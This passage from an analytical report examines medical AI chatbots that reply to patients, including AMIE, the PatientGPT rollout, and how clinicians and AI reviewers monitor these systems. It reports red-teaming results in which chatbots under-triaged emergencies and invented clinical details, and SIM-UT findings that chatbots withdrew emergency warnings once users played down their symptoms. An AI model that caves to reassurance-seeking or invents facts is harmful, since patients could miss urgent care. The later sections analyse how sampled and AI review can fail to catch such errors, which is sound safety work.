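Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) found much weaker performance in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which combined 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%. Only 17 of the studies compared models with physicians. Overall, the physicians were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Models were about as accurate as doctors in training but 15.8 percentage points less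 accurate than "experts," a category that included every physician who had finished training.

This result doesn't contradict the later studies, because most of the models were older and weaker. Of the studies reviewed, 54 tested GPT-4, 40 tested GPT-3.5, and none tested a model from the o1 series. One study in the review gave Llama 2 and several other open models detailed hospital records, and Takita and colleagues cite it as a sign that models may do much worse than physicians on realistic information. Brodeur and colleagues later found the opposite with o1, though on a different task.

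The average also mixes eye diseases, x-ray quizzes and general medicine. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because they had few cases or the model might have seen the cases in training. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* notes that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the prompts. The 52.1% is best read as a summary of research published up to June 2024, not as an estimate of how often a current model is wrong.

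The research teams behind the newer and more favorable results overlap. Rodman and Jonathan Chen of Stanford were authors of both Goh's diagnostic trial and the *Science* paper. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, was an author of those two and of the Microsoft study. Rodman is also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The *Science* paper lists funding from American government agencies, universities and foundations, and none from an AI company.

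I don't think any of this is a reason to dismiss the findings, especially since the result of Goh's diagnostic trial would have disappointed anyone hoping to sell GPT-4 to doctors. But Microsoft tested its own product on a benchmark it designed, and an independent repetition would be more useful than a more precise score.

### The argument for removing the physician

In Goh's diagnostic trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, and physicians who could use it scored 76%. Goh and colleagues warn against using these results to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight. The trial is still the most tempting evidence for less supervision, because the physicians seem to make the answer worse. If that were true of portal replies, a health system that requires review before sending would be paying clinicians to lower the quality of its messages. The finding that reviewers miss most planted errors could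 also be used to argue for less supervision, and the paper on management decisions mentions "the potential for standalone LLM applications in certain clinical scenarios."

One problem with the argument is that the physicians in the trial never saw the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. They worked on each case themselves, with a GPT-4 chat window they could use as much or as little as they liked, and its replies depended on what they typed. In prior review, by contrast, the clinician starts with a finished draft. The trial doesn't show whether physicians would have improved the 92% answers or made them worse by editing them.

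Another problem with the argument is that a clinician has already done a lot of work before the model sees a vignette. The woman's own message opened with a refill request and mentioned her puffy lips only in passing, before a question about her blood test. To turn this into the vignette above, someone had to recognize that the lips mattered more than the refill, ask about hives, new foods, her tongue and her breathing, and leave out the blood test. Once those facts are set out in four sentences, the diagnosis is fairly easy. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had also selected and summarized the cases in their trial, so it did not test whether GPT-4 could interview a patient.

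A model can also make the correct diagnosis but misjudge how quickly the patient needs care. It could rank angioedema first, which counts as correct under top-1 accuracy, and still tell the woman to mention it at her next appointment. Some researchers therefore score diagnosis and urgency separately. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023), GPT-4 and three physicians gave both for 45 vignettes. GPT-4 got 98% of the diagnoses right and the physicians 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. In some of their mistakes, the physicians took a minor problem for a serious one, such as constipation for a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Mistakes like these can lead to over-triage, which is usually safer than under-triage but sends people to the hospital unnecessarily.

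Finally, a good reply often has to ask for missing information. A vignette normally contains enough information to reach the reference diagnosis, so answering immediately doesn't lower a model's score. Answering a portal message the same way produces the confident explanations that Seegmiller and colleagues found in drafts where clinicians would have asked a question. Microsoft's study rewards models for asking questions, but the gatekeeper that answers them, unlike a patient, never forgets a symptom, misunderstands a term or stops replying. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes taking a history and reaching a diagnosis as "necessary but not sufficient" for clinical care, which also includes choosing tests, agreeing on a plan with the patient and following the illness over time.

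A fairer test for portals would start with patients' own messages and compare three kinds of reply: the model's alone, the model's after a clinician's review, and a clinician's written without a draft. Raters who didn't know the source would judge the urgency of the advice first, deduct points for harmful statements, and count an answer as an error if the right reply was a question. The model might still win, but the test would then measure how well it does the job a health system wants it to do.

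## Does that accuracy hold when the model talks to patients?

Clinicians choose which facts go into a vignette, but a patient writing through a portal has to choose them herself. She may leave out the one that matters because she doesn't know it's important. The woman with the puffy lips, for example, might not have mentioned the drug that caused them if she hadn't also needed a refill. A patient may also use everyday words that obscure the medical meaning, such as "sugar problem" for diabetes. She may then misread the answer or stop reading at the first reassuring sentence.

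Doctors take a history partly to deal with these problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

In July 2026, Hua's team tested how three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond to a vague first message. One of the four test cases began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." Later messages revealed that the patient took insulin, had skipped it and was breathing abnormally. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that most physicians missed in Biro's inbox experiment. All three models first gave home-care advice and a list of warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

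Across the four cases, 9 of 12 first replies included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, none gave self-care advice in the first reply, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The models did better with a patient who wrote "chest hurt," which sounds alarming immediately. The researchers chose the cases as demonstrations and ran each one once per model and condition, so the results show that recent models can fail in this way but not how often they do.

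Patients may also be poor judges of the answers they get. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand.

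### AMIE's consultations with trained actors

The guardrailed version of AMIE described earlier leaves the advice to a physician, but Google's original system gives patients its own assessment. For each reply, it summarizes what the patient has said, lists possible diagnoses and notes missing information. It then writes a draft and revises it for accuracy and tone. Google trained it on transcripts of real consultations and on simulated ones in which the model played the doctor, the patient and a critic.

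*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians from Canada and India. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios. For each scenario, an actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes each, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist physicians then rated the conversations, diagnoses and plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had produced them.

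AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians' whether only the first diagnosis counted or as many as the first ten, so its lead was not just because it gave longer lists. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. The specialists found no significant difference on their other two measures, which are important for safety: recommending escalation appropriately and not making things up.

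Text chat probably put the physicians at a disadvantage. Doctors usually take a history in person, by telephone or on video, where they can notice that a patient is short of breath or hesitating. They use written messages mostly for things like refills and test results. The physicians had only two practice sessions with the chat software, whereas Google had trained AMIE for this task. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have made it seem more attentive.

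This disadvantage is partly realistic for portals, where clinicians also work from text. But a physician worried by a portal message can call the patient or bring her in, which the experiment did not allow. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AMIE compares with ordinary medical care.

To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, Tu's team had it make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' chats. As scored by an automated rater, AMIE did about as well with these as with its own chats, and better than the physicians had. So the physicians had collected enough information, and much of AMIE's lead came from interpreting it better, which is the skill that vignettes already test. AMIE matched the physicians at asking questions, at least in text chat.

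The actors were also unusually good sources of information. They were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with experience of this kind of exam, so they would have known the purpose of a question about hives or leg swelling. When the researchers used a language model to simulate patients with different personalities, AMIE performed well with most of them, but its diagnoses were less accurate for simulated patients with low English literacy. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly to represent patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although ruling out disease is a large part of primary care.

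Google later tested AMIE on harder tasks, still with actors playing the patients. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) used 105 scenarios with skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents, and again found AMIE at least as good as primary care physicians. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* covers 100 cases spanning several visits.

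### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports the first test of AMIE with real patients in a clinic, which took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded this study. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. Peter Brodeur was also the first author of the *Science* paper on o1.

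One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarized their answers so that they could correct any misunderstandings, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to the patients or their clinicians.

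A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed because of the AI or asked to end the session. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected an AMIE message that described a past operation as upcoming.

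None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, a health system that handled 10,000 such chats a month would have about 300 that a physician would want to stop. The patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

Ninety-eight of the patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). It was in the top three for 73 (75%) and first for 55 (56%). A direct reply based only on AMIE's first diagnosis would have been wrong for more than four in ten patients.

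The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. No test confirmed it for 52 of the 98 patients, so the chart review often had to rely on the judgment of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list before the appointment. Clinicians completed surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these, they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In more than half of the other 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate on the diagnoses that no test had confirmed, though the difference could be due to chance.

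Evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. This may be partly because the clinicians could examine patients, open their charts and read AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the chat. Having less information is a reason to order more tests.

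#### What the clinic study can't show about direct replies

The most important gap is that the study did not test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency, because clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and those whose primary language was not English. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Portals receive messages from all the groups that were excluded or underrepresented, and nobody screens patients before they write.

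Even with this screening, two patients reached the chat before it became clear that they should have been excluded, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason recorded for the appointment did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. A portal that sorts messages by their stated purpose would have the same problem.

The supervising physician also spoke to each patient right after the chat to answer questions and correct any errors. A patient who had misunderstood AMIE, or believed something it made up, could have been corrected within minutes. The good safety record is therefore the result of AMIE and a physician together. Patients also rated the chat after this conversation, so some of their satisfaction may be due to the physician.

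Finally, every participant in this single-arm study used AMIE. Without a group of similar patients who went straight to their appointments, the researchers could not tell whether the chats made care better, worse or slower. Brodeur and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility, and it does show that a model can interview real patients competently under close supervision. To learn what happens without supervision, researchers would at least need to record what patients believed and planned to do before anyone corrected them.

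In the transcripts, AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, but it was not related to whether the diagnosis was right. A direct-reply system that escalated only when the model's confidence was low would probably miss many of the model's mistakes.

### When members of the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Oxford, tested whether ordinary people get useful advice from a model when no clinician is involved. The study recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, written as though the symptoms were their own. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

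The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

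| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | significantly better | no significant difference |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used the models. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were, and the models did not help people decide where to go for care.

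The drop from 94.9% happened in stages. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Much of this first drop seems to have come from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model toward one explanation.

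The second loss was larger. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answers even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. People turn to a chatbot partly because they can't tell which condition on a list fits them, as a clinician usually can.

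The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included part of an American telephone number and advice to call the Australian emergency line, though the participants were in Britain.

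The trial's participants weren't ill. A patient with a frightening headache might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully, or might be too unwell to do either. The scoring also favored long lists of conditions, because one correct condition was enough, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The models' 94.9% may therefore overstate how much accuracy there was to lose when people used them.

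The models' age is a bigger concern, since all three date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them. Better communication alone would not have solved the problem, because the models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases even when they had all the facts. Some newer products still judge urgency poorly. In a test described by *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health rated more than half of the clear emergencies as less urgent than they were.

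The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A company that tests a patient chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss serious failures that occur with real ones.

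### The comparison at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Connect is a virtual clinic run by the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai with the technology company K Health. Before seeing a physician on video, patients answer an average of 25 questions from the clinic's software in about five minutes. The software combines their answers with their medical records and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. It is a set of older machine-learning models and medical rules, not a language model, so its results can't be applied directly to chatbots.

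*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's recommendations with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The physicians could see the recommendations only if they scrolled down, and nobody knows how often they did. Physician reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful.

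The AI and the physicians got the same score in most visits. The AI did better in 20.8% of visits and the physicians in 11.3%. The AI's lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where it was more likely to follow guidelines and order a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Neither had an advantage for vaginal symptoms.

K Health developed the software and paid for the research, and its employees helped extract the data and judge the cases. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because the two formats looked different. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and controlled the interpretation, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic. Independent reviewers who didn't know the source might have found a smaller difference.

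The choice of cases also helped the AI. The study covered only five types of symptom for which earlier work had found the software accurate. It also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the software had withheld its recommendations because it was unclear whether the patient needed an emergency department. This is a sensible safeguard that a direct-reply system could also use, but the AI's score doesn't cover the cases in which urgency was hardest to judge.

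Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) compares recommendations from physicians and AI. The details of the study suggest that each is better at different things. Physicians did better when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video visit, for instance when she gave contradictory answers about shortness of breath. If the AI had replied to her directly, nobody would have asked her a second time. Physicians could also see things patients had not described, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

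### How the studies can all be right

AMIE's 90% in Boston and the figure of less than 34.5% in the Oxford-led trial measure different things. The first is based on what AMIE wrote in a list of up to seven diagnoses, and the second on what people wrote down after talking to a model. AMIE's figure is more comparable to the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the Oxford team's models mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE's newer model, its structured interview and the different patients could easily explain the remaining gap. Nobody measured how many of the Boston patients could have picked out the right diagnosis from AMIE's list.

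Patients get good advice from a model only if the important facts reach it, it interprets them correctly, and they understand what to do. The studies tested these steps under very different conditions:

| Study | Who supplied the facts | Who asked the questions | Who used the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE with actors | Actors with medical training | AMIE or a physician | Specialists, who scored it |
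| AMIE in the Boston clinic | Patients without emergencies | AMIE | Patients, after a physician's debrief, and their clinicians |
| Oxford-led trial | Members of the public, from a written scenario | Mostly the participants, who chose what to tell or ask | The same participants |
| Cedars-Sinai | Patients with five types of symptom | K Health's software, then a physician | Physicians, if they scrolled down |

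The models did best where the system led the interview and professionals used the result. In the Oxford-led trial, the only one that relied entirely on laypeople for the last step, participants' final answers left out about half of the relevant conditions the models had mentioned. This estimate is rough because some participants may have thought of a condition themselves.

A portal that answers a message immediately depends on what the patient happened to include, as most of the Oxford team's conversations did. Software that asks questions first, like AMIE, can recover some of what the patient left out. But even if it identified lisinopril as the cause of the woman's puffy lips, she could still miss the instruction to stop taking the tablets among seven possible diagnoses and two pages of advice. The reply would have to start with that instruction and make clear that it was meant for her.

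## How do systems that answer patients directly work, and how are they watched?

Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, offers patients a chatbot called PatientGPT that asks about their symptoms and then tells them where to seek care. Its maker, K Health, also made Cedars-Sinai Connect's questionnaire software, which did not use a language model. Hartford owns a stake in K Health, as Palmer reported in *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (2026), an article for the health news site STAT, so it has a financial interest in the product it is testing.

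### PatientGPT, from the question to the next step

A patient opens PatientGPT through a link in Hartford's portal, and the system can then read her medical record. According to Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026), she can ask for a plain-language explanation of her lab results, ask health questions, check for interactions between her medications and book a visit. PatientGPT also summarizes the conversation so she can paste the summary into a message to her doctor.

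In one of its two modes, PatientGPT answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base, sometimes adding facts from the patient's record. For example, if a patient taking the weight-loss drug Mounjaro asks about gut pain, the answer mentions her prescription.

PatientGPT switches to a "medical intake" mode when a patient asks about her own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing. The patient still types in her own words, but PatientGPT draws its questions partly from fixed clinical flowcharts. Palmer describes the tone in this mode as more brusque.

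In a flowchart of this kind, each answer determines the next step. In a hypothetical flowchart for facial swelling, the first question might be whether the patient's tongue is swollen or she has difficulty breathing. If so, she should go to the emergency department. If not, the next question is whether she has started a new drug in the past month. If she has, she should speak to a clinician that day. Clinicians can review and agree on every path in advance, which they can't do for every reply a language model might write. The same answers also always lead to the same advice. In the Oxford-led trial, by contrast, two people described a brain bleed in very similar words and got opposite advice.

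However, software still has to turn the patient's words into an answer that fits the flowchart. If she writes that her tongue "feels a bit thick," the language model presumably classifies that as swelling or not. The model also has to detect that an interview is needed. The woman taking lisinopril mentioned her puffy lips between a refill request and a question about a blood test, both of which suit the general mode. If PatientGPT explained the blood test but missed the mention of puffy lips, the flowchart would never start.

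Once it has enough information, PatientGPT recommends the emergency department, urgent care, Hartford's 24-hour telehealth service or a visit to the patient's primary care provider. If it recommends urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions.

This refusal guards against a weakness that researchers have found in other medical chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users talked to triage chatbots in several languages. The chatbots at first recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new facts, the chatbots withdrew the warning in their next reply and closed the conversation. In the Kenyan deployment, the chatbot initially kept its warning in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised the system, the versions that ran on ChatGPT and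 on MedGemma, a medical model, kept the warning in all nine.

A patient can't talk PatientGPT out of an emergency recommendation once it has stopped answering, but she can still play down her symptoms earlier in the interview. Its refusal to answer further questions also has a drawback, because a patient about to leave for the emergency department may reasonably want to know whether she should drive herself or take her next tablet.

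### Does PatientGPT operate autonomously?

Hartford HealthCare said that PatientGPT does not diagnose conditions, prescribe treatments or operate autonomously, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*. But TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* describes it as a tool that "autonomously answers patients' medical questions."

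PatientGPT doesn't treat anyone by itself. Hartford HealthCare and K Health designed it to hand patients over to a clinician whenever "ambiguity or risk persists" or the patient asks for one. But patients read its answers before any clinician does, so these are direct replies. The handover depends on the software detecting that a case is ambiguous. In the Boston study of another system, AMIE, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

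PatientGPT can't choose between the emergency department and a routine appointment without some assessment of what might be wrong. The claim that it doesn't diagnose can therefore mean only that it doesn't name a disease. A patient with a dangerous condition may depend more on being sent to the right place than on being told the name.

Hartford also made its statement in March 2026, during the pilot, when a health professional monitored every conversation. Since the wider launch in April, people have read only a small share of the conversations. If "autonomously" means without a person watching, Hartford's statement described the pilot more accurately than it describes the current system.

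### Emmie and Vanderbilt's assistant

Epic's chatbot, Emmie, works inside MyChart. Trevor Berceau, a director of research and development at Epic, told Newsweek that the company designed it to "help patients understand and manage their care." Millions of patients already use MyChart, so Emmie could spread faster than a product that each health system has to buy and connect separately.

The first launches were small. Sutter Health in California, the first to use Emmie, began with fewer than 100 people, who could ask about general wellness and their medical history. Emmie could respond by suggesting they book a visit. Reid Health, a rural system in Indiana and Ohio, turned on Emmie for a small group of employees in April 2026. The first feature, Chart Aware, answers questions about results and trends in the record, and a second explains scan results. Reid hoped to offer both to all its patients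 by mid-June. TechTarget reports that Reid could not afford a custom chatbot and chose Emmie because it already used Epic's software.

Explaining a test result can amount to giving advice, though it seems safer than advising on a symptom. If a chatbot correctly told a patient that small lung nodules are common and usually harmless, she might skip the follow-up scan her doctor ordered for hers.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee took a more cautious approach with an assistant, also inside MyChart, that helps patients write to their care team and gives no medical advice. It asks about symptoms or changes in treatment, then drafts a message that the patient can send or decline. Patients choose whether to use it and can stop answering its questions at any time. Chetan Aher, one of the center's associate chief medical officers, told TechTarget that patients who write through the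 portal want "an answer from their care team."

This design addresses one of the main problems in the Oxford-led trial, where many people left out important symptoms. If the assistant asked the woman about her tongue and breathing, the clinician would have those facts in the first message. But she would still have to wait for a reply. The assistant could also introduce errors, such as leaving her puffy lips out of a refill request, and she might not notice.

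### From red-teaming to tens of thousands of patients

Hartford and K Health first tested PatientGPT by red-teaming it, or deliberately trying to make it fail. Palmer reports that a preprint on this work found a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios. PatientGPT underestimated the urgency of some symptoms, directed some patients to the wrong place for further care and invented some clinical details.

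A failure rate of 8.5% depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to make the system fail. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the *Science* study of o1, told Palmer that such a rate isn't abnormal, and that a very low one would suggest the red-teaming wasn't good enough. Palmer adds that the figure is hard to interpret because the study that reported it did not specify which scenarios it counted as high-risk.

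The Gentle Light's *PatientGPT debuts at Hartford and may push health systems to improve care*, a summary on a news aggregator, gives a second high-risk failure rate for PatientGPT. It attributes a rate of about 5.9% to an internal Hartford study, compared with roughly 52% for general models in similar scenarios. It is unclear whether the 5.9% and the 8.5% come from the same test. They could reflect different versions of PatientGPT, scenarios or definitions of failure, so the lower figure is not evidence that the tool improved.

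The 52% also needs caution because it matches the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in a separate study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. If the 52% came from that study, the two systems may have been tested on different cases, and the claim of "nearly 90 percent fewer" serious errors would not be a fair comparison.

Hartford then ran a pilot of 400 real conversations in March 2026, which revealed no apparent safety issues, according to K Health founder Ran Shaul. "We think we passed the test," he told Palmer. How much the result proves is a matter of arithmetic. If the true failure rate is *p*, and conversations fail independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 is:

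(1 − *p*)^400

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same figure. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 0.75% for 400 trials. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would include about 75 failures.

The pilot provides weaker evidence about symptoms, the subject that matters most for safety. If about a third of the 400 conversations concerned the patient's own symptoms, as in Hartford's early testing, the upper limit for those roughly 133 conversations rises to about 2.3%. The limits also assume that the monitors would recognize every failure. If they would recognize only half, the overall limit doubles to 1.5%.

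The absence of failures in the pilot doesn't contradict the red-teaming result. If we assume that 2% of real conversations are high-risk and that PatientGPT fails in 8.5% of those, it would fail in 1.7 of every 1,000 conversations, and a pilot of 400 would have about a 50% chance of containing no failures. The 8.5% may be too high for ordinary use, since red-teamers look for weaknesses, but it may also be too low. Laurah Turner, an associate dean for artificial intelligence at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, warned that real patients would be messier, less predictable and less likely to seek urgent care on their own.

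In the week of April 13, Hartford began offering PatientGPT to tens of thousands of established patients. On May 19, the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) still described a pilot with nearly 400 conversations, probably from earlier information. Novant Health, which serves the Carolinas, announced in July that it would put PatientGPT into MyChart, as Jasmine Pennic reported in *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (2026). Atlantic Health in New Jersey followed in August, according to Fred Pennic's *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (2026). Hartford's pilot is weaker evidence for Novant and Atlantic than for Hartford itself, because their patients and local services differ.

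### How quickly would 20 conversations a day reveal a problem?

Shaul expects problems after the launch to be "very limited" and says "we will pick them up quite quickly." Clinicians now read about 20 randomly selected conversations a day. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure, they will come across one about every 50 days on average (1,000 ÷ 20).

The actual time could differ widely from that average. The clinicians would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 50 days, and about a 5% chance of seeing none in 150 days. Hartford also plans a study of each batch of roughly 1,000 new conversations, and reports to its AI governance board every 500 to 1,000 conversations. But at this failure rate, more than a third of batches of 1,000 would contain no failure, so a report of no failures would be only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe, even if someone had read every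 conversation in full.

The 50 days stay the same however many patients use the chatbot, but more use puts more patients at risk during that time. The table uses invented volumes and assumes one failure in 1,000.

| Conversations a day | Share that clinicians read | Failures in 50 days | Failures that clinicians read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

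Sampled review is also slow to detect a rise in failures. If an update to the underlying model tripled the failure rate to three in 1,000, the clinicians would see a failure about every 17 days. With 2,000 conversations a day, about 100 patients would receive a seriously wrong answer in that time, and the clinicians could not conclude from a single failure that the rate had risen.

Hartford could find failures faster by choosing which conversations to review according to risk. If every failure occurred in the third of conversations about symptoms, and clinicians read 20 of those a day, they would also find one about every 17 days without any rise in the failure rate. But reviewing only conversations in which PatientGPT had switched to intake mode would miss the woman whose puffy lips it overlooked, because her chat would have stayed in general mode. A sensible scheme would also include some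 randomly chosen conversations, which would give the health system an unbiased estimate of how often the chatbot fails.

### What an AI reviewer adds

K Health uses software to check PatientGPT in at least two ways. Review agents inside the system compare its responses with clinical guidance K Health loaded in advance, and HIT Consultant (2026) reports that this happens before the patient sees an answer. A separate AI agent then reviews every conversation around the clock. Only the first check can stop a dangerous answer. The second relies on someone to correct it, so its value depends on how soon a clinician acts on an alarm, which Palmer doesn't report.

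The obvious advantage of an AI reviewer is that it can read everything. At 2,000 conversations a day and one failure in 1,000, there would be 100 failures in 50 days. A reviewer that recognized 60% of them would find 60, compared with one in the clinicians' random sample. (Stanford's software for checking AI drafts detected 58% of the errors that a physician had labeled, so 60% is not an unreasonable guess.)

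The AI reviewer's main drawback is false alarms. If it flagged 5% of sound conversations, clinicians would receive about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 84 would be real. They would have to read five times as many conversations as they do now. Hartford could make the reviewer less sensitive, but the reviewer would then miss more failures.

#### When the reviewer shares the chatbot's blind spots

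An AI reviewer is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. Suppose PatientGPT tells the woman that her lips are nothing to worry about because the swelling has gone down. A reviewer based on the same model, with the same guidance, may make the same error and pass nearly every failure of this type. The board would then see a misleadingly low failure rate and might cut back on human review.

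One precaution is to use a reviewer model from another company. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge so that no model scored answers from its own provider. This probably helps with quirks of one company's training. But *SIM-UT* found that chatbots running on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma all gave way when patients played down their symptoms. Models from different companies learn from similar text, and developers generally train them to be agreeable.

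That finding comes from models that were talking to patients, and a model may do better as a reviewer. It reads the finished conversation without a user pressing it for reassurance, and it can be instructed to look for warnings that the chatbot withdrew. The Kenyan revision also suggests that developers can correct a shared weakness once they know about it, so the failures that nobody has thought to look for are more worrying.

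Changing the model doesn't help if a necessary fact is missing. If a vomiting patient never mentions that she takes insulin, and the record doesn't show it, both the chatbot and the reviewer may accept food poisoning as the likely cause. The reviewer may even have less information than the chatbot. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Gemini scored the latest answer using only the last five turns of the conversation, so its score could not have reflected a symptom mentioned only at the beginning of a long chat.

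Checking the conversations an AI reviewer flags is easier than finding the problems it misses. In the same study, one researcher read 100 conversations from each country and found a concrete fault in all 128 that Gemini had labeled high-risk. This suggests that Gemini rarely flagged conversations wrongly, in one person's judgment, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers Gemini had rated as safe. Zakharov, Gil and colleagues, at the health AI company John Snow Labs, tested 11 models on 690 red-teaming scenarios, and their human reviewers found clinical failures that the automated scoring had missed.

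To find the kinds of failure that the AI reviewer misses, clinicians therefore have to read conversations that it passed. Hartford's random sample of 20 a day should include many of these, but few would contain a failure. If the AI reviewer caught 60% of failures, it would miss only 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, and the clinicians would find one about every 125 days. Hartford could learn more quickly by testing the AI reviewer on a few hundred conversations written to contain known errors, including overlooked symptoms that the patient mentions only in passing. No patient would be involved, so the test could safely include the most dangerous mistakes.

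### Amazon's test for patient-facing agents

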